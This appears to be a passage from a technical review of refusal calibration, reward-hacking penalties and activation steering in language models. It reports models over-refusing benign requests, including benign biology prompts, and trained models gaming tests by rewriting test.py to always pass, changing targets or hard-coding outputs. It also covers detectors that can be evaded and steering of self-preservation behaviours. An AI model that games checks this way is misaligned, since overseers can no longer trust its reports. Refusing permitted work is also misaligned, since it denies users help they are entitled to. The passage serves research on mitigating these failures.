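Youden's J is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. It is 1 for a model that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that refuses at random, at any rate. Suppose model A refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 60 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 80 and 5. A refuses more requests of both kinds, but its J is 0.30, compared with 0.75 for B.

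The paired political prompts raised J from 0.59 to 0.84, even though the model refused fewer harmful requests. With training on refusals alone, a rough J calculated from the political prompts and XSTest rose only from 0.07 to 0.11, so the model hardly got better at telling the two sets apart. However, J weights both rates equally, so a developer who considers a missed harmful request much worse than a false refusal should look at each rate separately.

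Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 older open models refused harmless prompts and how often they responded unsafely to harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). On OR-Bench, a large set of machine-written prompts that sound harmful, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and responded unsafely to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.8% and 0.2%. These results are compatible with a trade-off during training. More refusal training tends to make a given model refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike, but some models are much better than others at telling the two apart.

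Biology makes the distinction particularly difficult, because the same technique can serve medicine or weapons. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ mainly in the protein involved. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They tested 19 models available in May 2026, including these five:

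| Model | Refusals of dual-use requests | Refusals of benign requests | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate of all 19 models, but it refused benign and dual-use requests at nearly the same rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and it answered none that Opus 4.6 had usually refused. Twenty-one of those 23 prompts were benign and two were borderline. The refusal rate for dual-use requests could not increase because it was already 100%.

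Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration. For ordinary researchers it clearly was one, but because the older model passed the test perfectly, the test cannot show whether the newer model resists determined attackers better. The test also measures the whole service, including any filters that Anthropic runs around the model. Nearly all of the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, which is consistent with a filter that returns a few standard messages, so training may have had little to do with the change.

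J also depends on which requests count as harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.13 when the harmful set consisted of the dual-use requests, and 0.92 when it consisted of 15 requests with an openly harmful aim. The dual-use requests come with a legitimate research purpose, so answering them is not obviously a mistake. Developers have to decide what the model should refuse before they can use J to measure how well it refuses those requests and answers the rest.

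### Changing what the model learns from refusals

If false refusals arise because harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes receive similar updates, making the model represent the two groups differently should help. Lu and colleagues added a stage before refusal training to do this. Using the 250 harmless XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts, they trained roughly the lower half of the network to push the groups' activations apart at a middle layer, and kept the later layers frozen. This reduced K between the groups. They then ran the standard refusal training.

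The XSTest results afterwards are weak evidence because the model had trained on those prompts, but the improvement carried over to other sets. Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 34% after refusal training alone and 53% when the researchers added the XSTest prompts to the refusal-training data. Safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. Llama-3-8B improved from 59% to 85% on OR-Bench, but its accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by five and six points. A language model acting as judge also chose the ordinary refusal-trained versions of both models slightly more often.

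Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the refusals themselves. A typical training response begins with a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a reason. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, rewriting the refusals in several ways:

| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless OKTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
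|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |

The polite phrase was almost as damaging as the apology, even though it isn't a refusal. The problem seems to be the fixed opening. When the responses to harmful requests all begin with the same words, all the updates from those examples raise the scores of those words, and the model can learn to produce them whenever a request contains a dangerous-sounding term. Reasons such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" depend on the request and start differently each time.

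Kim and Kim tested this further by adding the stock phrase only to refusals of requests that contained one particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. The results for "money" were less clear. The share of harmless "money" questions that the model answered fell from 60% to 36% when the phrase accompanied that word, but it also fell to 42% when the phrase accompanied any of the other words. There were only 50 questions per word, so some of these differences could be noise.

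Training on reasons alone also reduced false refusals in the other three models tested. It did not weaken resistance to jailbreaks. Llama gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 21% when trained on the usual format. The main drawback was on MaliciousInstruct, where the rate of harmful answers rose by four percentage points for Llama and six for Mistral-7B. Rewriting refusals takes little work, so this is a sensible first remedy, as long as the developer then tests the model on direct harmful requests.

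False refusal rates from different papers are hard to compare. Lu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B answered 79% of harmless XSTest prompts after standard refusal training, while Kim and Kim report 39% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals made up about 5% of Lu and colleagues' training examples and 20% of Kim and Kim's. The papers also counted refusals differently, with Lu and colleagues searching the responses for refusal phrases and Kim and Kim using a language model that included partial refusals.

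### The safety tax

Refusal training can also make a model worse at mathematics, science or programming. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax in 2025. They studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, the definition is

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after)

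An improvement therefore counts as zero tax. False refusals do not count at all unless the model refuses the reasoning problems themselves.

Huang and colleagues' dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful requests with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model s1.1-7B on this dataset in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, and its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. They suspected that the data were too unlike the model's own writing, so they asked the model to restate each piece of reasoning and each refusal in its own words. They used the original wherever the new version was too long or merely commented on the task. They repeated this with two datasets that contain more detailed safety reasoning.

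| Training data | Reasoning accuracy, original text | Reasoning accuracy, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

The average safety score rose from 38% to at least 96% in all six cases. Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost with DirectRefusal but only a fifth of that lost with STAR-1, so unfamiliar text cannot fully explain the losses. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that developers often train longer than they need to.

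DirectRefusal did much less damage in *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), where it lowered average reasoning accuracy by 4.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.9 points for the 1.7B version and 0.2 points for the 4B version. The two studies used different models and also trained them differently. Lee and colleagues trained a small add-on to the weights, whereas Xie and colleagues changed all the weights and used a larger step size. The safety tax of a dataset therefore depends partly on how hard a developer trains on it. The definition also leaves out false refusals, which rose from 0.8% to 32.0% on XSTest for the 4B model while its reasoning hardly changed.

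Lee and colleagues' own method trains a model on its own safe reasoning. They put an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, record the model's reasoning and response, and discard anything that a safety classifier rejects. The model then trains on the accepted responses without the instruction, together with its normal answers to harmless prompts. (López-Ávila and colleagues based their refusal data on this recipe.)

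Training on the model's own acceptable responses should change the model little, for the same reason as in the handwritten-digit experiment. If the classifier accepts a share α of the model's normal responses to a prompt, a model that gives only accepted responses must have a KL divergence from the original of at least −ln α, which is 1.61 when α is 20% and 0.01 when α is 99%. The method is exactly optimal only for harmless prompts, because the instruction to refuse changes the mixture of responses to harmful ones.

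For Qwen3-1.7B, this training cut harmful responses from an average of 46.6% to 22.5% on three benchmarks. Reasoning accuracy fell by half a point, and false refusals rose from 1.2% to 2.0%. On the 0.6B model, DirectRefusal reduced harmful responses to 30.7%, compared with 37.4% for training on the model's own responses, but it raised false refusals to 83.6%, compared with 6.4%.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. A language model scores whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the response contains anything harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. They call these rewards verifiable, although they rest on another model's judgement. Training also includes mathematics, programming and general problems, and a correction applies whenever the safety gradient g_s conflicts with the reasoning gradient g_r:

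corrected g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] × g_r

If g_s is (1, −1) and g_r is (0, 1), their dot product is −1, and removing the part of g_s that would have worsened reasoning leaves a corrected safety gradient of (1, 0). This protection is approximate because it holds only for small steps, and it covers only abilities represented in the reasoning data.

Refusal training lowered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average score on reasoning and knowledge tests from 65.5% to 64.8%, but its score on one of the two programming tests fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. False refusals on three benchmarks rose from 4.7% to 47.7%, or to 22.3% when training also rewarded good answers to harmless prompts. The safety scores published with the 64.8% average are identical to those of the version trained without harmless prompts, so the average evidently belongs to that version, which refused nearly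 half of the harmless requests. Developers using this method should measure reasoning again on the version they intend to deploy.

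## Penalising a behaviour during reinforcement learning

A model rewarded when its code passes a test can earn that reward by writing correct code or by changing the test. Changing the test is reward hacking, and developers can suppress it by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever they detect it. Consistency training sometimes reduces reward hacking too, but a penalty targets it directly. A weak penalty may change almost nothing, but a successful one often raises task accuracy, because cheating tends to replace honest solutions.

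Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same problem, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on the other responses' scores.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability q and then earns a reward of 1. Cheating passes the test with probability h, but the developer always detects it and reduces the reward to 1 − p. Failure earns nothing. The expected rewards are

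honest work: q

cheating: h × (1 − p)

Honest work earns more when q > h(1 − p), or

p > 1 − q/h

If q is 0.4 and cheating always passes, so that h is 1, the penalty has to exceed 0.6 to make cheating earn less than honest work. With a penalty of 0.5, cheating still earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.4 for honest work. With a penalty of 0.75, cheating earns only 0.25.

A developer can also make honest work earn more reward by raising q, for example by including easier problems. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their code. Both models ended up cheating when trained on medium and hard problems. When trained on easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still turned to cheating. Limiting how many correct solutions could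 contribute to each training step made the cheating start sooner. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also found that including easier problems can reduce reward hacking.

The formula leaves out a strategy that beats both of the others, which is to try to solve the problem and cheat only if that fails. With q at 0.4, h at 1 and a penalty p of 0.75, this strategy earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, against 0.4 for honest work alone. It keeps its advantage until p reaches 1, because below that a penalised cheat still earns more than an honest failure.

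Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) can reinforce cheating even when cheating is penalised, because it compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Suppose seven of eight responses fail and earn 0, and the eighth cheats. The cheat is above average whether it earns the full reward of 1 or a penalised reward of 0.25, so training reinforces it either way. The original version of GRPO also divides each response's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example, that makes training reinforce the cheat as strongly as it would without the penalty.

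Detection errors also raise the threshold. If the developer catches a share d of the cheats, the penalty must exceed (1 − q/h)/d, which is 0.75 in the example when d is 80%. False alarms raise the threshold further because they reduce the reward for honest work.

Finally, the reward may include a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, and this penalty can itself lower accuracy. In an experiment from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% and cancelled a reduction in hacking that training otherwise produced. The effect seems to depend on where the developer applies the penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applied one only to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, which left the responses free to change. Hacking stayed below 3% on three tasks without any change to the reward, and accuracy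 was the same or better.

### Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which cheating is easy to do and to measure. In the number game Countdown, the player combines a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. The model receives solution.py, which contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and test.py, which checks the answer. It returns both files and may edit either.

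For example, the numbers might be 6, 83, 96 and 10, with a target of 57, which can be reached with 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. One trained model tried a few combinations, concluded that none worked, and rewrote the test so that it always passed. Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target using the original numbers. A response counts as reward hacking when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. Training used the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, so the true reward could measure accuracy independently.

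Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 15,600 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed its test, including some in which o4-mini had edited the test, and about 1.2% of the final set were cheats. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. Fine-tuning on data with this small share of cheats led Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, to cheat on more than 96% of problems by the end of reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

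The researchers then compared four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B:

- Defensive prompting added an instruction not to modify the test, in a mild version and a strict one.
- Reward penalties of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 applied to responses with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.
- Inoculation prompting told the model about the loophole during training and left that text out afterwards.
- Filtering removed the cheats from the worked solutions before fine-tuning, with no change to the reinforcement learning.

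| Remedy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Strict defensive prompt | Fell to zero |
| Mild defensive prompt | Levelled off near 0.40 |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early in training, then partly recovered |
| Reward penalties | Recovered and kept improving |
| Filtering the worked solutions | Reached about 0.78, the highest of all |

All four remedies reduced hacking to below 20%. The prompts worked faster than the penalties, and larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. But the hacking rate alone doesn't show whether a model stopped cheating by solving more problems or by failing more of them. With the strict prompt, for example, the model hardly cheated but didn't solve any problems.

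The remedies probably differ in true reward because they reinforce different behaviour. A penalty makes a correct solution earn more reward than a cheat, so training directly favours correct solutions. With a defensive prompt, both still earn the same reward, which may be why the prompts did worse. That doesn't explain why true reward fell to zero, and Khalifa and colleagues don't explain it either. With inoculation prompting, almost every training response used the loophole, which left few correct solutions to learn from. Filtering prevented the model from learning to use the loophole, so nearly all of the reward came from solving problems.

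The filtered run suggests that q can reach about 0.78, and the unmitigated model's hacking rate suggests that h is close to 1. These values put the threshold at about 0.22, which all three penalties exceed. Earlier in training, q was presumably lower. If it was 0.4 at some point, only the largest penalty was sufficient then, which would fit the better results from larger penalties. This comparison is only a consistency check, because its value of q comes from a different run. It also doesn't rule out that the models cheated as a last resort. A model that solved 78% of problems and cheated on the rest would have a hacking rate of 22%, not far above the 20% that all the remedies stayed under.

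The penalty also doesn't always require the true reward, which its formula uses but most developers don't have. In Countdown-Code, a wrong answer can pass only if the model has edited a file, so comparing the files before and after is enough to catch it. Filtering requires checking the answers themselves, but only once, before training. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where that check is possible and a penalty otherwise.

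### Transfer to other programming tasks

Khalifa and colleagues next gave their models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and from a collection of harder LeetCode problems. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They used a separate language model to look for solutions written only to pass the visible tests, for instance by returning the expected answers for those inputs.

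The hacking rate here is the number of cheating solutions divided by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests. Suppose one model passes 50 of 100 problems, 10 of them by cheating, and another passes 10, 5 of them by cheating. The second model seems more honest when the rate is calculated over all problems, at 5% against 10%, but it cheats in 50% of its passing solutions, compared with 20% for the first. Dividing by all problems would also give a perfect score to a model that failed everything, even though its failures are no evidence of how it would obtain a reward. The hacking rate still needs an accuracy figure beside it, because it doesn't measure how many problems the model passed.

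Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 3% to 38% after the full Countdown-Code training. The model had learned to override a test during training, but on HumanEval it wrote answers to fit the visible tests, so more than a single trick had transferred. As the penalty increased, the rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. Penalising one kind of cheating therefore also reduced another, though the HumanEval rate remained well above the original 3%.

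*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* offers further evidence that suppressing reward hacking need not reduce accuracy. It compared interventions on Qwen3-4B in a programming task and a medical conversation task. The best interventions performed about as well as training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. But results varied considerably between training runs, so a single successful run is weak evidence that an intervention works.

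### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses the kind of deliberate trigger that Gautam and colleagues tested, an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and is removed afterwards. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

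Because the inoculation instruction is in plain English, any user can type it, which may bring the behaviour back. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming solutions with hard-coded test answers. Without inoculation, the model hard-coded answers to 96.3% of new problems. With a version of inoculation that mixes in clean examples, this fell to 4.9%, but it rose to 75.6% when the researchers typed the training prompt or something close to it. The original model hard-coded answers 31.5% of the time when given the same prompts.

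Africa and Holmes replace the English prompt with a new token, which the developer removes before deployment so that nobody can type it. With this method, the hard-coding rate was 4.4% without the English prompt and 29.7% with it, and the share of correct code was about the same (65%). The method worked less well on Gemma, where the English prompt still produced hard-coding 73.7% of the time, and it failed to suppress sycophancy. These experiments used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Still, a low hacking rate after inoculation seems to hold only for prompts unlike the training prompt, so a developer should also test the model with the training prompt.

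### Weak and strong penalties

Khalifa and colleagues tried no penalty above 1. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, did, with the reward

R − λ × s

where R is 1 if the solution passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and s is a detector's score between 0 and 1. The detector reads the model's activations while the model writes code. When s is 1, λ plays the same role as p.

Qwen3-8B was trained on programming problems for 120 steps, with a prompt that allowed it to print the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. In some runs, all the visible tests were correct. In the others, called mixed runs, some tests had a wrong expected answer, so only a shortcut could pass them. The results below all come from new problems with correct tests.

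| λ | Training problems | Cheating, as a share of passes | Honest passes, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mixed | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | Mixed | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | Mixed | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | Mixed | 2.7% | 27.4% |
| 0 | Correct tests only | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| 2 | Correct tests only | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| 10 | Correct tests only | 4.7% | 28.7% |

A λ of 0.5 had almost no effect, whereas values of 2 and 10 nearly eliminated cheating and more than tripled the share of honest passes. Some honest solutions pass the visible tests but are still wrong. The share of attempts that were honest and passed both the visible and hidden tests rose from 5.1% to 17.4% with a λ of 10 and correct tests.

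The simple threshold does not account for the result at λ = 1. If honest attempts succeed about 30% of the time and cheating always passes, the threshold is 0.7, so a λ of 1 should have been enough. Jiang and colleagues point out that when λ is 1 or below, a detected cheat can still rank above an honest failure. For example, with a λ of 1 and a detector score of 0.9, the cheat earns 0.1 and the failure may earn close to zero. On the problems with wrong tests, where honest work could never pass, even this small difference favours cheating.

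Longer training sometimes makes a weak penalty effective. After 260 to 360 steps with a λ of 1, cheating had disappeared and 21.3% of attempts were honest passes. With a λ of 10 and a newer detector, the cheating rate was 0.8% and honest passes were 19.9% of attempts, down from about 30% with the same detector during the first 120 steps. Longer training with a strong penalty therefore isn't necessarily better.

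These rates are much higher than a developer would normally see, because the prompt permitted cheating. Under a neutral prompt, the untrained model took shortcuts on 0.9% of attempts. The comparison between penalties is more informative than the absolute rates.

A penalty from an imperfect detector can teach a model to evade the detector instead of dropping the behaviour. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that a strong enough detector penalty, combined with a strong enough KL penalty, reliably produced honest models. Developers should still measure the behaviour with something other than the detector they trained against.

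### Additive and multiplicative penalties

An additive penalty subtracts an amount from the reward, and a multiplicative penalty scales the reward down. Wu and Tang compared the two in their programming task. Code that ran earned 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3, so a successful cheat earned 3.5. As a detector they used a direction in the activations associated with taking shortcuts. Each response's score, z, is its position along that direction, in standard deviations above the group's average. For responses with z above zero, the rewards became

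additive: r − αz

multiplicative: r × (1 − α × σ(z))

where r is the original reward, α is the strength of the penalty, and σ(z) rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. Responses with lower scores kept their full reward.

Each cell in the table below gives the hack rate, then the pass rate on LeetCode problems, with α set to 2. The researchers measured the pass rate when the model had no access to the test function, so cheating could not inflate it.

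| Model | No penalty | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% / 1.2% | 64.8% / 4.2% | 24.9% / 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% / 1.9% | 47.8% / 3.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% / 11.5% | 47.9% / 13.2% | 18.1% / 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% / 14.0% | 44.0% / 16.2% | 16.0% / 24.5% |

The multiplicative penalty gave less hacking and more correct solutions on every model. Its pass rates were still lower than those from training without access to the test function, which were 15.2% for Phi-4-mini and 6.8% for Llama.

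Wu and Tang argue that multiplication concentrates the penalty on high-reward cheats, while subtraction takes the same amount from responses that earned little. They are right, but with an α of 2 the multiplicative penalty is also much stronger. For a cheat with z = 1, the additive penalty reduces the reward from 3.5 to 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, while the multiplicative penalty reduces it to 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6. An honest failure that runs and has a low score earns 0.5, so only the multiplicative penalty makes the cheat earn less than the honest failure.

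Results at other penalty strengths fit this explanation. With α at 1, the same cheat still earns about 0.9 under the multiplicative penalty, more than the honest failure, and Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 84.0%. With α at 2, any response with z above zero already gets a negative reward. The hack rate fell to 24.9%, and stronger penalties changed it little. The additive penalty can also push cheats below honest failures if α is large enough, but at 5 it lowered the pass rate. Both forms penalise correct solutions that happen to score high on the detector, so the detector's mistakes do more harm as the penalty gets stronger. It would be fairer to compare the two forms' pass rates at the same hack rate.

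### Penalties when no answer is correct

Tasks such as counselling and fiction have no test to pass, so the reward often comes from a model of people's preferences. Training can then teach habits that raise the reward but make the responses worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on both tasks. Without penalties, about 60% of its counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic".

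The developer can hardly list such habits in advance. Baldo and colleagues had another language model inspect a sample of responses every five training steps and describe any suspicious pattern that the preference model seemed to reward. A judge then checked every response for the listed patterns, and each match subtracted 0.5 from the reward. The penalty for a pattern ended when it no longer appeared in the sampled responses.

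| Final score on a separate benchmark | Preference model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties lowered the preference model's scores but improved quality on both benchmarks. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties and also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the penalised model. When Kimi-K3 graded it instead, the difference was slightly larger (3.54 against 4.06).

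Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the preference model by retraining it with about 15,000 extra comparisons that targeted the patterns they had found. When they trained against the new version, the scores it gave again rose while quality eventually fell, and most of the patterns that appeared were new.

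## Suppressing a behaviour at run time by steering activations

Activation steering suppresses a behaviour without changing the model's weights. Added code shifts the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a steering vector at one layer. The size of the shift serves as λ, and a developer can change it from one request to the next. Removing the code restores the original model exactly.

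### Building a steering vector and reading its strength

The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour. For sycophancy, both texts might contain the same user's opinion and question, with one ending in an answer that agrees with the user and the other in an answer that doesn't. The developer runs the model on both texts, records the activations at the answer, and averages the differences:

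v = (1/N) × Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here N is the number of pairs, hᵢ⁺ is the list of activations for the text in pair i that shows the behaviour, and hᵢ⁻ is the list for the other text. Whatever the two texts share, such as the subject of the question, mostly cancels out. When the model later writes a response, the layer's activations x become

x′ = x + α × v

A positive coefficient α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

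An α of −1 means little on its own, because its effect depends on how long v is compared with the activations already there. That varies between layers and between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports a dimensionless dose:

η = |α| × m / r

where m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. (Raj first rescales the vectors for different behaviours so that all of them have the same length at a given layer.) If m is 5 and r is 50, an α of −1 gives a dose of 0.1. At a layer where r is 200, the same α gives a dose of only 0.025, and it would take an α of −4 to reach 0.1. Equal doses can still have unequal effects, since a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others.

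### Choosing a layer and a strength under a capability budget

Raj wanted to know how far a developer can steer before the loss of task accuracy exceeds a capability budget ε. The experiment used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction or shutdown, preserving oneself, preferring immediate rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems. Each question offered two answers, and the behaviour score was the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. Raj steered every model both towards and away from every behaviour, which makes 56 cases. The procedure has four steps:

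1. Build a vector at every layer from one set of examples.
2. Choose the layer on a separate set of examples, looking only at the behaviour. Raj tried α = 1 and α = −1 at every layer, then tested strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one. The chosen layer had the largest combined effect in the two directions.
3. Choose the strength at that layer. Rule out every α that might cost more than ε on MMLU, on ARC-Challenge (science questions) or on HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a scene). Of the remaining values, take the one with the strongest effect on the behaviour. If none is useful, take zero.
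4. Freeze the layer and the strength, and retest both the behaviour and the three benchmarks on new questions. Don't change anything afterwards, whatever the result.

In the third step, Raj accepts a steering strength only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stays within the budget on every benchmark. Suppose steering changes the outcome on 60 of 1,500 questions, fixing 30 wrong answers and spoiling 30 right ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but the lower end of the interval is slightly below −1.0 points, so this strength would miss a budget of 1 point.

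The retest applied the same rule to accuracy and also required a behavioural effect that was clearly above zero.

| Budget ε | Cases with a nonzero strength | Passed both retests | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The survival rate leaves out the cases where the procedure chose no steering. When those are included, only 16% of the 56 cases ended with a setting that worked within a 1-point budget, compared with 71% at 3 points. Of the 24 nonzero settings chosen for the 1-point budget, 23 still changed the behaviour in the retest, but only nine stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks. Raj notes that some of these settings may have failed because the confidence bounds were cautious, without any real damage to accuracy. A developer who can tolerate only a 1-point loss needs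 more test questions than were used here.

The effects on behaviour were moderate but stable, with an average shift in probability of 12.5 percentage points on the examples used for selection and 12.4 points on new ones. Like the survival rates, these averages combine weakening a behaviour with strengthening it, so they don't show how well suppression alone works.

To test whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the answers, Raj replaced the steering vector in each of the 109 distinct settings with three kinds of substitute, 20 of each: random directions of the same length, vectors built from the same pairs with the labels swapped at random, and random directions scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. All three had average effects close to zero. The real vector's effect was above the 97.5th percentile of effects from the same-length random directions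 in 96% of settings, from the KL-matched directions in 84%, and from the label-swapped vectors in 72.5%. The last figure is probably lower because swapping labels at random leaves some of the original direction in the vector, and rescaling then enlarges it. The effect therefore depends on the learned direction, but this doesn't prove that the model has a single mechanism for the behaviour.

### Damage outside the protected tests

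Raj then tested the 3-point settings on tasks not used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%, so the steered models were somewhat worse at predicting ordinary writing.

The GSM8K figure is uncertain. The test had only 64 questions, so each one is worth 1.6 points, and the fall was clearly more than chance in only 14 of the 56 cases. All 14 steered versions of a model are compared with the same unsteered score, so a lucky unsteered run would exaggerate every loss. But larger doses tended to do more damage on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for mathematics and 0.82 for text prediction, which is hard to explain if the damage is only noise. One likely reason for the difference from the protected benchmarks is that they only require the model to compare ready-made options,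 while a GSM8K solution takes many steps and the steering vector shifts the activations at each of them.

Steering one behaviour also changed the others. At a fixed dose of 0.2, this spillover averaged about 3.6 points when steering was applied 42% of the way through the network, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths tested. The layers that Raj's procedure picked for the Llama and Mistral models lie between 35% and 52%. Choosing a layer on behaviour alone may therefore favour layers where spillover is greatest. A developer with enough computing time could also apply the budget when choosing the layer.

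Multiple-choice results were also an unreliable guide to free-form answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored responses to 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, where a higher score means more of the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

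Suppression worked well for sycophancy and a little for refusal, but steering away from hallucination slightly increased it. The table also omits some of the worst outputs. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, its responses to seven of the 24 prompts had not ended even after 4,096 tokens, so those prompts were excluded from the comparison.

Sycophancy vectors also partly transferred to new subjects. Raj tested vectors built from questions about language-technology research on politics, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases and clear in nine of those. Vectors with a clear effect on the subject they were built from typically kept a little under half of that effect on the other subject.

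### Why another study found much larger losses

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (February 2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues reported far worse damage. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that chooses which features to change in a model's activations and by how much. It finds these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. They asked for 14 styles, such as humorous, empathetic or concise, while Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions.

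Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% on the 8-billion-parameter model and from 85.5% to 73.4% on the 70-billion-parameter one. The paper's headline losses are slightly larger because it uses prompting as the baseline. Asking for the style in the prompt did not reduce accuracy, but it changed the style less than steering did.

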